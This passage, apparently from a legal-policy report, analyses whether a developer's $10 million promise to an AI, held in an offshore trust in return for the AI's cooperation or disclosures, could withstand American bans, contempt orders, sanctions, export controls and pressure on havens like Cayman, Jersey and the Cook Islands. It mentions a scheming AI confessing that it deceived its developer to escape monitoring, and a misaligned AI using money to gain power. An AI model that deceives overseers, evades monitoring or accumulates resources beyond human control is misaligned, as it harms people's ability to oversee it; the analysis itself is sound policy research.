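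UniCredit's case differs in a way that helps the trustee, because RusChemAlliance supported UniCredit's request and the judges were not taking anything away from an unwilling opponent. The trustee would oppose the developer's request and could say that the debt is still due. The judges also mentioned a 2017 family case in which a court set aside a mother's consent to ending her lawsuit over children whose father had taken them to Iraq, because she had consented under severe duress. A large AI company would find it difficult to make a similar argument, but the trustee could use the American order as evidence that the developer did not make the request freely.

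Since December 2024, European Union law has barred member states' courts from giving effect to Russian orders made under Article 248. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales thought a similar British rule might have been a reason to refuse UniCredit's request. Such a rule would not have saved the bank from the penalty in Russia.

### A developer that kept no powers

The California developer would have a much better impossibility defence than the Andersons if it had paid the $10 million irrevocably, could not benefit from the trust, and could not replace the trustee or instruct anyone who could. The order against the Andersons covered assets that they held or controlled, or that others held for their benefit, and this trust's money would fit none of those descriptions. Congress could authorise a broader order, but the developer still could not make the trustee obey.

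A court would also find it easier to believe that the developer had given up control of the money. The Ninth Circuit found it hard to imagine that a rational person would send millions of dollars overseas and keep no control over them. That suspicion makes sense when people move their own savings, but companies routinely give up control of money when they pay for work, and this developer would have received an AI's cooperation in return. Records of what the AI disclosed and what the disclosure was worth would help prove that exchange.

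The harder argument is that the developer itself created the impossibility. Lawrence was trying to defeat a claim he already expected to lose, whereas a developer that pays before any ban exists deprives nobody of money it owes them. An American judge could reasonably treat the two differently. But if the board's papers describe the trust as a way to defeat a future American order, the trust will resemble the Andersons' "asset protection plan". A payment made while Congress is debating a ban would look worse than one made years earlier.

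A developer that keeps no powers over an AI's trust still has other property within Congress's reach. Congress could require any developer that had paid an AI to give the Treasury an equal sum, and a company with billions of dollars in American banks could not defend itself by saying that it was unable to pay. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish a payment as a crime if it was lawful when made, but leaves more room for retroactive civil laws. Requiring the equal sum would leave the money in the AI's trust, but it would make other developers much less willing to pay in advance.

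### The people in the running example

The table assumes that the home state has moved to compulsion and that its courts will issue whatever orders the law allows.

| Person | What an American judge could order | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that has not paid | Keep the money | It obeys, whether or not it wanted to pay |
| Developer that paid but can replace the trustee | Appoint a trustee who will return the money | It obeys, and a duress clause may or may not stop the transfer |
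| Developer that paid and kept no powers | Ask the trustee to return the money | The trustee refuses, and the developer probably has a defence |
| Director who is also the protector | Use the protector's powers to recover or block the money | The director obeys or faces fines and jail |
| Proxy living in the United States | Hand over money already received and drop any claim for more | The proxy obeys or faces fines and jail |
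| Proxy living abroad | The same, if the court has personal jurisdiction | The order matters if the proxy has American property or visits the United States |
| Cayman trustee with no American business | Return the money, if the court has personal jurisdiction | The trustee can probably ignore the order |

Directors can be held in contempt even if they aren't parties to the lawsuit. Under the federal rules of procedure, an injunction against a company also binds its officers, employees and agents once they have notice of it, along with anyone who actively helps them disobey it. A finance director who knew of an injunction against further payments and still approved the next instalment would therefore be personally in contempt.

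Directors would also have much less reason than Lawrence to hold out. He stayed in prison over money he might enjoy later, but a director would go to jail for an AI's benefit. Even directors who believed strongly in keeping the promise would have families and careers to consider, and their colleagues could replace them with people who would comply. An AI should assume that directors will use any power they have kept as soon as a judge seriously threatens them.

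Proxies are more likely to care about the promise, since the AI would choose them for that reason. But an American proxy who had received $1 million under Nardo's scheme would hold it as personal property, in an account that a court could freeze without the proxy's help. A British proxy with a British account would be safer, though perhaps only if they gave up travel to the United States, as the officers of RusChemAlliance avoided travelling abroad. That would be a serious sacrifice for an AI researcher, whose colleagues and conferences may well be in California.

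A developer that doesn't want to keep its commitment might welcome a repatriation order. It could make a feeble request to the trustee, as the Andersons did, or use every power it had and then blame the judge. The trustee would find it hard to prove which powers the developer had used willingly. The safest deed gives the developer no powers, whatever its managers say about their intentions.

A judge could also block the promised payment without seizing or freezing the money. If the trustee may pay only after three researchers in San Francisco certify that the AI cooperated, an order forbidding them to sign would leave the $10 million in Singapore indefinitely. The judge could also order the developer to delete the model or withhold the records of the model's conduct. To reduce this risk, the parties could appoint certifiers in other countries and send them the evidence as soon as the AI has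 done its part, while sending it is still legal.

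## How far do home regulators reach over a multinational developer?

Large AI developers have subsidiaries in many countries, and a foreign subsidiary could promise the $10 million instead of the California company. If Congress later banned such payments, the trustee would want to know whether the ban covered an American-owned company in London.

### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

A state may regulate conduct with which it has a genuine connection. The least controversial connection is territory, which covers a manager's instruction in San Francisco to make a payment, wherever the money ends up. Nationality is almost as well accepted, so Congress can forbid an American finance director living in London to approve a payment there.

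A state can also base jurisdiction on the effects that foreign conduct has within its borders. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers accused of agreeing to restrict the cover available in the United States. The reinsurers argued that English law allowed their conduct, but the Court saw no true conflict between the two countries' laws because English law did not require that conduct.

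The most disputed ground for jurisdiction is control of a foreign company by the state's own nationals. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice treated a company as a national of Canada, where it was incorporated and had its registered office, although Belgians owned most of its shares. On that view, a London subsidiary is British even if its owners are American. The United States has nevertheless often regulated American-owned foreign companies.

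### The presumption that statutes stop at the border

American courts assume that federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares abroad sued in New York, because the alleged fraud began at the bank's subsidiary in Florida. The Supreme Court held that some deceptive conduct in Florida was not enough, because the main American law against securities fraud covers only purchases of shares listed on American exchanges and other share purchases made in the United States.

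In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the European Community and 26 of its members accused an American tobacco company of helping drug traffickers launder money. The US Supreme Court set out the test in two steps. A court first asks whether the statute clearly applies abroad. If it doesn't, the court identifies the statute's "focus" and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. The racketeering statute passed the first step in part, because some of the crimes it lists can only happen abroad. But the Court required private claimants to show an injury in the United States, so a statute may reach further when the government enforces it than when a private party sues.

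If Congress enacted the one-sentence ban imagined earlier for California, its opening words, "No person may transfer", would be too general to overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. Directors of a London subsidiary who decided in London to pay from a London account would probably be outside the ban. A prosecutor could reply that the statute is about AIs, and this AI is on computers in the United States. *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), a trade mark case, weakens that reply because the Supreme Court required domestic conduct and held that domestic consequences were not enough.

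The presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for reading statutes, so Congress can override it by saying so in a statute. Less than a month after *Morrison*, Congress passed a law meant to let the government, though not private investors, bring some cross-border fraud cases. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York relied on *Morrison* to hold that the government could not use a warrant to make Microsoft hand over emails stored in Dublin. In 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers to produce customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether or not it is in the United States.

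The CLOUD Act deals with customers' data, so it would do little to help officials obtain the developer's own weights. But if the Cayman trustee used an American cloud company to store its correspondence about the AI, an American warrant could reach those files even if they were in a Singapore data centre.

### Regulating the parent

Congress could model a ban that covers subsidiaries on sanctions law. Since 2012, American sanctions on Iran have applied to foreign companies that Americans own or control. A company is covered if Americans hold at least half its shares, hold a majority of its board seats or otherwise control its actions. If it makes a forbidden deal, its American parent pays the civil penalty. The government can therefore collect from a parent in California without having to punish a subsidiary in London.

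The rules on Cuba also cover foreign subsidiaries. Most other American sanctions programmes cover only the American company and its foreign branches, which are legally part of it, as Bankers Trust's London branch was. A separately incorporated subsidiary is usually free to act, but its American parent generally may not approve, finance or guarantee the transaction. The Iran rules, for example, also bar an American company from changing its procedures so that a foreign affiliate can do business that previously needed American approval. A developer that waited for a ban before giving its London directors authority to pay could break a rule like that.

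American sanctions can apply to a company with no American owner if its payments involve American banks. CSE TransTel, a Singapore company, had contracts in Iran and paid its suppliers in US dollars from a Singapore bank account. In 2017 it and its parent agreed to pay the US Treasury about $12 million over 104 transfers, on the basis that they had caused American banks to export services to Iran. Dollar payments are therefore risky for a foreign subsidiary even where, as in the Libyan case, an English court would not accept the American ban as an excuse for not paying a debt.

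Placing the trustee abroad could give the President another power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, allows the President to block property in which a foreigner has an interest, in response to an unusual threat from abroad. A San Francisco foundation with only American connections would be hard to target under the Act. A Cayman trustee is a foreigner, so the remaining question would be whether the threat comes from abroad when the AI is in the United States.

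### Model weights and advanced chips

Export controls matter if the promise includes running the AI abroad or if the developer wants to move abroad. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if the foreigner is in the United States.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. The government never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that most of the rule, including the classification for weights, was formally rescinded on 19 November 2026. Model weights no longer have a separate entry on the American control list, but unpublished weights made in the United States probably remain subject to the general export rules, which require licences for embargoed countries,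 blacklisted recipients and certain military uses.

Even without a standing rule, a home government can restrict a developer by directive. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

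Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restrictions on these two models the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government was worried that users could bypass the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, which Anthropic considered a narrow problem. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) asks what legal basis there is for treating access to a hosted model as an export, since the weights never leave the developer's computers.

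A similar directive would disrupt the running example even if it did not mention money. The Cayman trustee and any British proxies are foreigners, so they could no longer ask the AI how it wanted the money spent. Foreign researchers could not question the AI to find out whether it had cooperated. The developer should therefore record the AI's wishes and give the trustee a copy when they sign the contract.

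The November rule also affects where an AI could run. Advanced chips sent to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil now need an American export licence, unless the receiving company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, justifies the requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by citing the risk that chips will be diverted.

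To buy advanced chips and run the AI in Singapore, the trustee would need such a licence. It could instead rent computing time there from an American cloud company, but the AI would then depend on another business that the home state controls.

### When two governments give opposite orders

In the 1960s, Fruehauf-France, about two-thirds owned by an American company, agreed to supply trailers to the French truck maker Berliet. Berliet planned to export them to China, which was under an American embargo. The US Treasury ordered the parent to have the contract cancelled. The French directors asked a court to appoint a temporary administrator to run the company, and the Paris Court of Appeal approved the appointment in *Fruehauf v. Massardy* (1965). The court thought that breaking the contract would ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work. The administrator carried out the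 contract, and the Treasury did not punish the parent because it had lost control of the subsidiary.

*Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v. Sensor Nederland* (1982) arose from President Reagan's attempt to stop a Soviet gas pipeline. In June 1982 he extended American export restrictions to foreign companies under American control. Sensor, a Dutch company with a parent in Houston, then refused to deliver 2,400 strings of geophones (instruments that detect ground vibrations) because its French customer was sending them to the Soviet Union. The customer sued in The Hague.

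The Dutch judge asked whether any accepted ground of jurisdiction supported the American order. Nationality did not, because Sensor was a Dutch company and a treaty between the two countries recognised it as one. The effects ground failed too, since sending the geophones to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect within the United States. The judge ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones, with a penalty of 10,000 guilders for each day they were late.

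*Sensor* is a better precedent for the trustee than *Fruehauf* because the customer in *Sensor* could enforce the contract against a wholly owned company. Fruehauf-France had French directors who wanted to perform the contract, whereas a developer's wholly owned subsidiary may have no director willing to defy its parent. But the American government would have a stronger argument about effects within the United States than it had in 1982, because the AI is there and Congress might think that a payment rewards the AI for being dangerous.

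The parent company's government can also punish a subsidiary for obeying the local government. In August 1982, France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship compressors for the same pipeline. When Dresser France complied, the US Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology. Britain used a 1980 statute on the protection of trading interests to forbid several companies from obeying the American restrictions. The conflict ended when Reagan lifted the restrictions in November. A similar penalty would seriously harm an AI developer's subsidiary, because it probably relies on its parent's models and on chips that American rules control.

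The European Union has a standing law for this kind of resistance. The blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids companies incorporated in the EU from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It also stops EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those sanctions. A company may comply if the European Commission finds that refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

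In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet services to an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch. In November 2018, after the United States restored its sanctions, the company cancelled the contracts early without giving a reason. Its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

The EU's Court of Justice held that the blocking statute's ban on complying with American sanctions applied even though no American authority had contacted the company. A business can normally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a national court can treat the cancellation as void. This remedy must not impose a disproportionate burden on the company, so the court has to weigh the company's likely losses against the statute's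 aims and consider whether the company applied for permission to comply with the sanctions.

None of this would currently help an AI's trustee. The blocking statute covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex, so the EU would have to add an American ban on paying AIs. The EU created the statute to protect European trade from American foreign policy, and it has no comparable interest in payments to an AI in California. Even if the EU added the ban, the statute would bind a subsidiary in Dublin but not its California parent, which could still obey the ban.

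### Which AI laws follow the developer?

The main laws on frontier AI pay little attention to where a developer has its headquarters.

| Law | What brings a developer within it |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar test of size, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
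| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based |

SB 53 does not require a developer to have an office in California. The US Constitution and California's presumption that its statutes don't apply outside the state would limit the law's reach. Because the law counts affiliates' revenue, a large group can't avoid the main duties by training its models through a small subsidiary. The EU goes further in one respect by generally requiring providers outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it before they sell a general-purpose model there.

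None of these laws forbids paying an AI, but they could bring the promise to a government's attention. Under SB 53, a developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If a schemer confessed to such conduct in return for the $10 million, the developer might therefore have to report the confession by that deadline. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Officials who read the report before the developer pays would have time to object.

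In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more hostile law, which would ban superintelligent AI and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

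*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of their bill, applies the ban to any "person or entity". It deals with other countries by committing the United States to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls. It does not say that the criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, apply to foreigners who develop AI abroad. If the bill is no more explicit, the presumption against extraterritoriality would probably limit those penalties to conduct in the United States, but the bill's export controls could still affect developers elsewhere.

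The bill could ruin the bargain even though it would not ban payments to AIs. The new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, which might include the AI that earned the money. A company that broke the law would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". If that happened to the developer before it paid, the trustee might have to claim the $10 million as one of the developer's creditors.

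### Manus and the limits of relocation

A developer might hope to escape its home state's rules by leaving. The AI company Manus tried something like this with China. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025, Manus launched an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports by itself. That year the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and reincorporated in Singapore.

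Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion at the end of December 2025. Chinese officials began an investigation soon afterwards and blocked the purchase on national security grounds in spring 2026, although it had already closed and both companies were based outside China. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to unwind the purchase.

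Meta complied. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that certain users had generated since the purchase. It said this was necessary "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". By September its founders were back in charge, but its ownership was still unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions about the Chinese technology company Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

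Moving to Singapore allowed Manus to avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies, but it did not persuade China that the technology and the people had stopped being Chinese. Manus had left China only months before the sale. A company that had been in Singapore for ten years and had developed its technology there would have been a harder target. Meta also had reasons to cooperate, because it sells a great deal of advertising to Chinese companies.

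China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) describes the outcome as a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal, so the case is weak evidence of what governments usually do, but good evidence of what a determined government can do. The companies undid the purchase themselves, so China did not need a Singapore court to declare it void. An American government could put similar pressure on a developer that had moved to London but still had American customers. The Manus case also involved deleting data, and a forced separation could destroy the records that prove an AI cooperated.

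### Could a London subsidiary pay after a ban?

Suppose the developer's London subsidiary signed the promise together with its parent and has $10 million of its own in a British bank. Congress then bans payments for an AI's benefit, but Britain does not. Whether the subsidiary can lawfully pay depends on how Congress wrote the ban.

| American ban | Can the London subsidiary pay? |
|---|---|
| Covers "persons", without mentioning conduct abroad | Probably, if it makes the decision and the payment without help from the United States |
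| Also forbids Americans to approve, finance or support a payment | Yes, but the parent and any American directors must stay out of it |
| Covers foreign companies that Americans own or control | Not under American law, and the parent pays the penalty |
| Penalises anyone who causes an American bank to handle a payment | Yes in sterling, but a dollar payment is risky |

British law would allow the payment in every row, and an English court could order it, which makes the third row the difficult one. The trustee could sue the subsidiary in England, as the French customer sued Sensor in The Hague, while the American government fined the parent for each payment. A parent facing large fines would probably use its power as shareholder to replace the London directors. The trustee could still enforce an English judgment against the subsidiary's bank account, unless the new directors had already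 moved the money.

The subsidiary needs its own obligation to pay. If the parent alone had promised the money, the London directors would be giving away their company's funds to pay the parent's debt. English law requires them to promote the success of their own company, so they would have to explain what it gained. If the subsidiary signed the contract from the start and received something in return, such as the right to use the AI's security reports, its directors could pay the money as the company's own debt.

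The subsidiary also needs to have the money before the ban. A later transfer from California would be the parent's own conduct in the United States, which even the narrowest ban would cover. But if the developer can put $10 million in a subsidiary in advance, it can usually put it in a trust instead. A trust would be safer, because the developer owns the subsidiary and can take money out of it. A subsidiary is more useful as a second debtor for amounts the developer may owe, depending on the AI's future conduct.

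### Moving the headquarters

If the developer moved only its registered office to London, the United States would still be its home state, because its computers, its weights and most of its managers would be there. Only rules that depend on where a company is incorporated would stop applying, and Congress can write those rules to cover companies that move abroad. American tax law already treats a company that moves abroad on paper as domestic if its former shareholders still own at least 80% of the new parent and the group has little business in its new country.

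A real move abroad would free the developer from more American law, but it would require exporting the model weights. No general rule now requires an export licence for every advanced model, but the June directive shows that the Commerce Department can require one for particular models without new legislation. A government that disliked payments to AIs and saw a leading developer leaving would have strong reasons to impose that requirement. American employees would also remain subject to any ban that covered citizens abroad.

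The choice of destination affects the developer's access to chips. In Singapore, the developer would lose the exemption for groups with an American headquarters and would need licences for new advanced chips. Britain is not among the five countries added in November. But the United States kept its worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which extends American controls to certain chips made abroad with American technology. A developer in London would therefore still depend on American policy for the advanced chips it needs.

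*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes wide international shareholding in the companies that develop advanced AI, partly to reduce the risk of expropriation. The companies' headquarters would stay where they are, and investors in many countries would have a reason to object if one government took a company over. The proposal would protect an AI less, because shareholders lose nothing when a government forbids their company to pay $10 million to a trust, and some might prefer that the company keep the money.

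No developer would move its headquarters to protect a promise that small. A developer moving for other reasons should still pay what it promised before it leaves, because American officials reviewing the move could refuse to let it transfer the model weights abroad unless it cancels the promise.

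## Will the sheltering jurisdiction stay favorable?

The Cayman trustee in the running example can probably ignore an American order but must obey a Cayman one. If the $10 million has to be held for thirty years, Cayman's parliament could change the trust law at any point in that time, since no parliament can bind its successors. If a jurisdiction has a 2% chance of becoming unfavorable each year, its protection has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 55% chance of lasting thirty.

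### How stronger states apply pressure

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries whose controls it considers weak. Banks elsewhere then check transactions with those countries more closely or stop handling them. The European Union keeps a similar list and a separate one for tax. Since 2020, Cayman has been added to all three lists and later removed. It got off them by tightening its rules on investment funds and company ownership, and it kept its purpose trusts.

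These lists target a country's controls, so a trust whose founder and source of money are known should be fairly safe from them. An AI that instructs the trustee could still cause difficulty, because FATF's standards require trustees to identify whoever ultimately controls a trust, and bank forms have no field for an AI.

A threat to a bank's dollar business works faster. The US Treasury can bar American banks, which clear most dollar payments, from holding accounts for a particular foreign bank. In February 2018 it only proposed doing this to ABLV, a Latvian bank, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing. If the trust's bank in Singapore faced such a threat, it would have far more to lose than the fees on one account. Banks can also be cautious without official prompting. In June 2026, Oxford Law Blogs noted that neither FATF nor Britain lists the Cook Islands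 as high-risk, but banks may still apply extra checks to transactions there.

Governments also collect evidence and freeze property for one another, under treaties or their own statutes. Jersey froze a local trust's property in 2013 and 2014, according to Hamblen, Stephens and Rose, judges of the Privy Council in London, which is Jersey's highest court of appeal. The trust's founder, Robert Tantular, had been close to a collapsed Indonesian bank, and Indonesia wanted help gathering his assets. Jersey also froze a sum believed to exceed $300 million after an American court traced it to corruption in Nigeria, according to the Government of Jersey's *Privy Council refuses appeal in Nigerian money laundering case* (2018).

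Countries usually give this kind of help only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law. Cayman has no known law against paying for an AI's benefit, so an American request based only on an American ban should fail there. Prosecutors might do better by alleging something that is a crime almost everywhere, such as fraud or corruption. They might allege, for example, that the developer's managers hid the payment from shareholders.

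Cayman has a further weakness as a British overseas territory. The British government can extend its sanctions there by an Order in Council, without a vote in Cayman's parliament, and can impose other laws as well. In 2020, after Cayman's legislators narrowly rejected a bill on same-sex partnerships, the governor, whom London appoints, enacted a partnership law anyway. An American government that wanted Cayman to outlaw trusts for AIs could therefore ask Britain to impose the ban. New Zealand cannot legislate for the Cook Islands, which is in free association with it. But New Zealand supplies much of the Cook Islands' aid, and suspended some of it in 2025 over agreements the Cook Islands had made with China.

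### Switzerland and the UBS clients

Since the 1930s, Swiss law had made it a crime for a banker to reveal a client's affairs. In February 2009, American prosecutors charged UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, with helping Americans hide accounts from the Internal Revenue Service. According to the US Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the bank agreed to pay $780 million and to identify some of its clients immediately. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had ordered it to hand over data on 255 clients.

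The IRS also had a summons for the names of 52,000 account holders. According to the timeline in the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Agreement between the United States of America and Switzerland*, the Swiss government told a court in Miami on 7 July 2009 that Swiss law prohibited the handover and that it had prepared measures to implement that law. Six weeks later, on 19 August, it agreed to process a request covering about 4,450 accounts within a year. These accounts had once held an estimated $18 billion, according to ABC News' *UBS will give IRS 4,450 names of suspected tax cheats*. The IRS (2009) said it would receive substantially all the accounts it had originally been interested in.

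In January 2010, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court declared FINMA's order unlawful and, in a separate test case, stopped the government from sending a client's data under the August agreement. The government then revised the agreement to make it formally a treaty that expressly covered serious, continued tax evasion. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Parliament approves UBS Agreement* (2010) reports that the larger chamber approved it by 81 votes to 61, with 53 abstentions, and that parliament decided not to allow a referendum. A month later, the Federal Administrative Court rejected another client's complaint.

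Switzerland's highest court also upheld the handover of the 255 clients' data. The Bundesgericht's *Übergabe von Kundendaten der UBS durch die Finanzmarktaufsicht (FINMA) an das US-Justizdepartement* (2011) explains that the court agreed the banking statute gave FINMA no power to lift secrecy. But a government may use general police powers against a grave and immediate danger, and FINMA had good reason to think that an American indictment would bankrupt UBS and severely damage the Swiss economy.

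The clients had correctly understood the statute they relied on, but it did not protect them. Switzerland surrendered their names, which was enough because they lived in the United States and the IRS could pursue them there. The AI's trust in the example would be safer in this respect, because it has no secret owner to expose and American officials would need the money itself. But Switzerland held out for months over thousands of rich customers, and no bank or government would risk nearly as much for one $10 million trust.

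### Jersey and Roman Abramovich

Jersey, a self-governing British dependency in the English Channel, has a large trust industry and its own firewall statute. The Jersey Evening Post's *Details of legal battle between Abramovich and Jersey revealed after gagging order* (2025) recounts how Jersey gave the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich residency in 2016–2017, and how substantial assets moved to the island from trusts that could benefit him. Officials had compiled a report that mentioned possible money-laundering risks, though it relied on uncorroborated public sources.

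Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Jersey sanctioned Roman Abramovich on 10 March. On 12 April, Jersey's attorney general obtained a *saisie judiciaire*, a court order freezing assets worth more than $7 billion on suspicion that they came from crime. According to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council's *Roman Arkadyevich Abramovich (Appellant) v His Majesty’s Attorney General (Respondent) No 2*, such an order transfers the property to an officer of the court until the investigation and any prosecution end. The freeze applied even though Abramovich's children had received the beneficial interest in the assets before the sanctions.

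The police later admitted that they had obtained search warrants in the case unlawfully, and apologised. The Independent reports that a court official called the government's failure to supply Abramovich's personal data "extreme" and ordered it to pay his costs. But the Royal Court refused to lift the freeze on the money in June 2024, the Court of Appeal agreed in 2025, and on 12 November 2025 the Privy Council refused to hear a further appeal because it saw no arguable point of law.

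The litigation over Abramovich's data continues. Sharp (2026) reports in *‘Put your cards on the table’, Abramovich’s lawyer tells Jersey ministers* that the Royal Court ruled on 5 October 2026 that the government could not present evidence in Abramovich's absence. More than £5 billion was still frozen that month.

Abramovich denies the allegations. *Abramovich lawyers renew claim Jersey investigation is politically motivated* (Bailey, 2026) reports his lawyers' argument that Jersey courted his investment from about 2016, and that the investigation relies on a 2012 English judgment that officials already knew about. Jersey's government rejects any suggestion of bad faith and says that ministers have no influence over the attorney general. No court has accepted that the motive was political. But if the lawyers are right about the 2012 judgment, Jersey justified freezing his money in 2022 partly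 with information that had not stopped it from accepting that money in 2016.

Jersey's firewall did not help here, because the freeze came from Jersey's own prosecutor under Jersey law. A trust for an AI should face much less suspicion about where its money came from. The risk is instead that a prosecutor might treat the AI's planned spending as criminal. The case shows that suspicion alone can make money inaccessible for more than four years.

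### What the Cook Islands gave up

FATF put the Cook Islands on its first list of uncooperative countries in June 2000. The islands then had about 30 offshore banks, 6,000 international companies and 2,000 international trusts. The US Treasury told American banks to examine transactions there with special care.

The Cook Islands changed its banking and criminal laws to get off the list. The IMF describes a new banking law, a Financial Supervisory Commission, and a set of anti-money-laundering acts passed in May 2003. The new rules required offshore banks to have a real presence on the islands, and the acts provided for extradition, seizure of criminal proceeds and help to foreign prosecutors. FATF removed the country from the list on 11 February 2005, more than four and a half years after listing it. *Advisory Withdrawal*, from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, then told American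 banks that the extra scrutiny was no longer necessary. Nauru, another Pacific island state, came off the list eight months later, after changing its laws to close up to 400 offshore banks, according to RNZ's *Nauru taken off money laundering blacklist* (2005).

The Cook Islands kept the trust law, and its strict rules for creditors were still in force when Adamczyk (2024) described them in *An isolated island nation is a tax haven for the ultrarich*. The legislature also passed a law in 2021 that lets couples set up a trust whose assets stay together if they divorce, according to *The Cook Islands*, a guide by the trust company Southpac.

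That record is encouraging for anyone who fears creditors, since the law has survived a blacklisting and two decades of bad publicity. It is less encouraging for an AI, because the Cook Islands kept its defences against private claimants but gave up some of those against foreign police and prosecutors, whom a hostile home state would use. The trust could rely on the surviving law only while making payments for an AI's benefit was not also a crime in the Cook Islands.

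### Which pattern would a trust for an AI follow?

The Cook Islands had a strong reason to protect its trusts. It has about 15,000 people, and Adamczyk describes the trust business as its largest source of economic activity after tourism. A single trust for an AI would bring in almost nothing by comparison. If trustees charged 1% a year, a $10 million trust would produce $100,000 in fees, and the government would receive only part of that. A thousand such trusts would produce $100 million a year, or more than $6,000 per inhabitant, which might be worth defending, but they would also attract far more foreign attention than one would.

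A small state could legislate against trusts that take instructions from AIs without endangering the rest of its trust industry. It could pass a short act and assure its other customers that nothing had changed for them. Cayman might not even need an act, because a judge there could hold the purpose of the AI's trust contrary to public policy after one alarming incident abroad.

A sheltering jurisdiction also has to consider its own safety. Cook Islanders lose nothing when an American surgeon hides savings from a patient, but a misaligned AI that used its money to gain power might harm them along with everyone else. Their government could therefore turn against the trust without any foreign pressure. It might instead favor the trust, since the AI earned the money by revealing something dangerous, and future AIs may stay silent if nobody pays.

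This suggests that the trust would probably fare more like UBS's clients than like the Cook Islands' trust industry, at least if the United States put pressure on the sheltering jurisdiction. The trust might last for decades if US officials took little notice of it.

LoPucki's point that software-run companies need only one permissive country applies only partly to trusts. A trust can register almost anywhere, but its money has to be in a bank. An international agreement against trusts for AIs would therefore need only the countries whose banks hold and move large sums, and FATF can already put pressure on the rest. FATF expanded its scope to terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. More than 100 jurisdictions, including the Cook Islands, have also agreed to exchange information about bank accounts automatically.

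Governments would find it harder to agree on AIs than on terrorism, which they broadly agreed was bad. Some governments might want to make such bargains themselves, or might doubt that AIs have interests at all. A serious incident involving an AI could remove much of that disagreement within a few months.

### Could the trust move in time?

A clause that moves the trust elsewhere could protect it from new legislation, because sponsors announce a bill and it usually takes months to pass. Even the revised Swiss agreement took ten months from the first deal to parliament's vote. But moving would not have helped the bank clients it covered, since the IRS wanted records of accounts they already had.

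Executive action leaves much less time to move. Jersey announced on 1 March 2022 that it was examining assets linked to Russia, and it imposed sanctions on Abramovich nine days later. A bank can easily take longer than that to accept an unusual new customer. A late attempt to move can also create legal trouble. According to Duane Morris' *Jersey*, the authorities there are investigating an attempt to transfer one company's assets after the sanctions began.

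Moving the money alone would also not be enough. Ogier's *The Tantular litigation* explains that a Jersey freeze has no geographical limit and can cover property abroad if the court has personal jurisdiction. Tantular's trust, for example, owned an apartment in Singapore through a holding company, according to the Government of Jersey (2023). If Cayman's courts used a similar power, keeping the $10 million in Singapore would not protect it from an order to the Cayman trustee. The trust would need a new trustee in another country as well as a new governing law.

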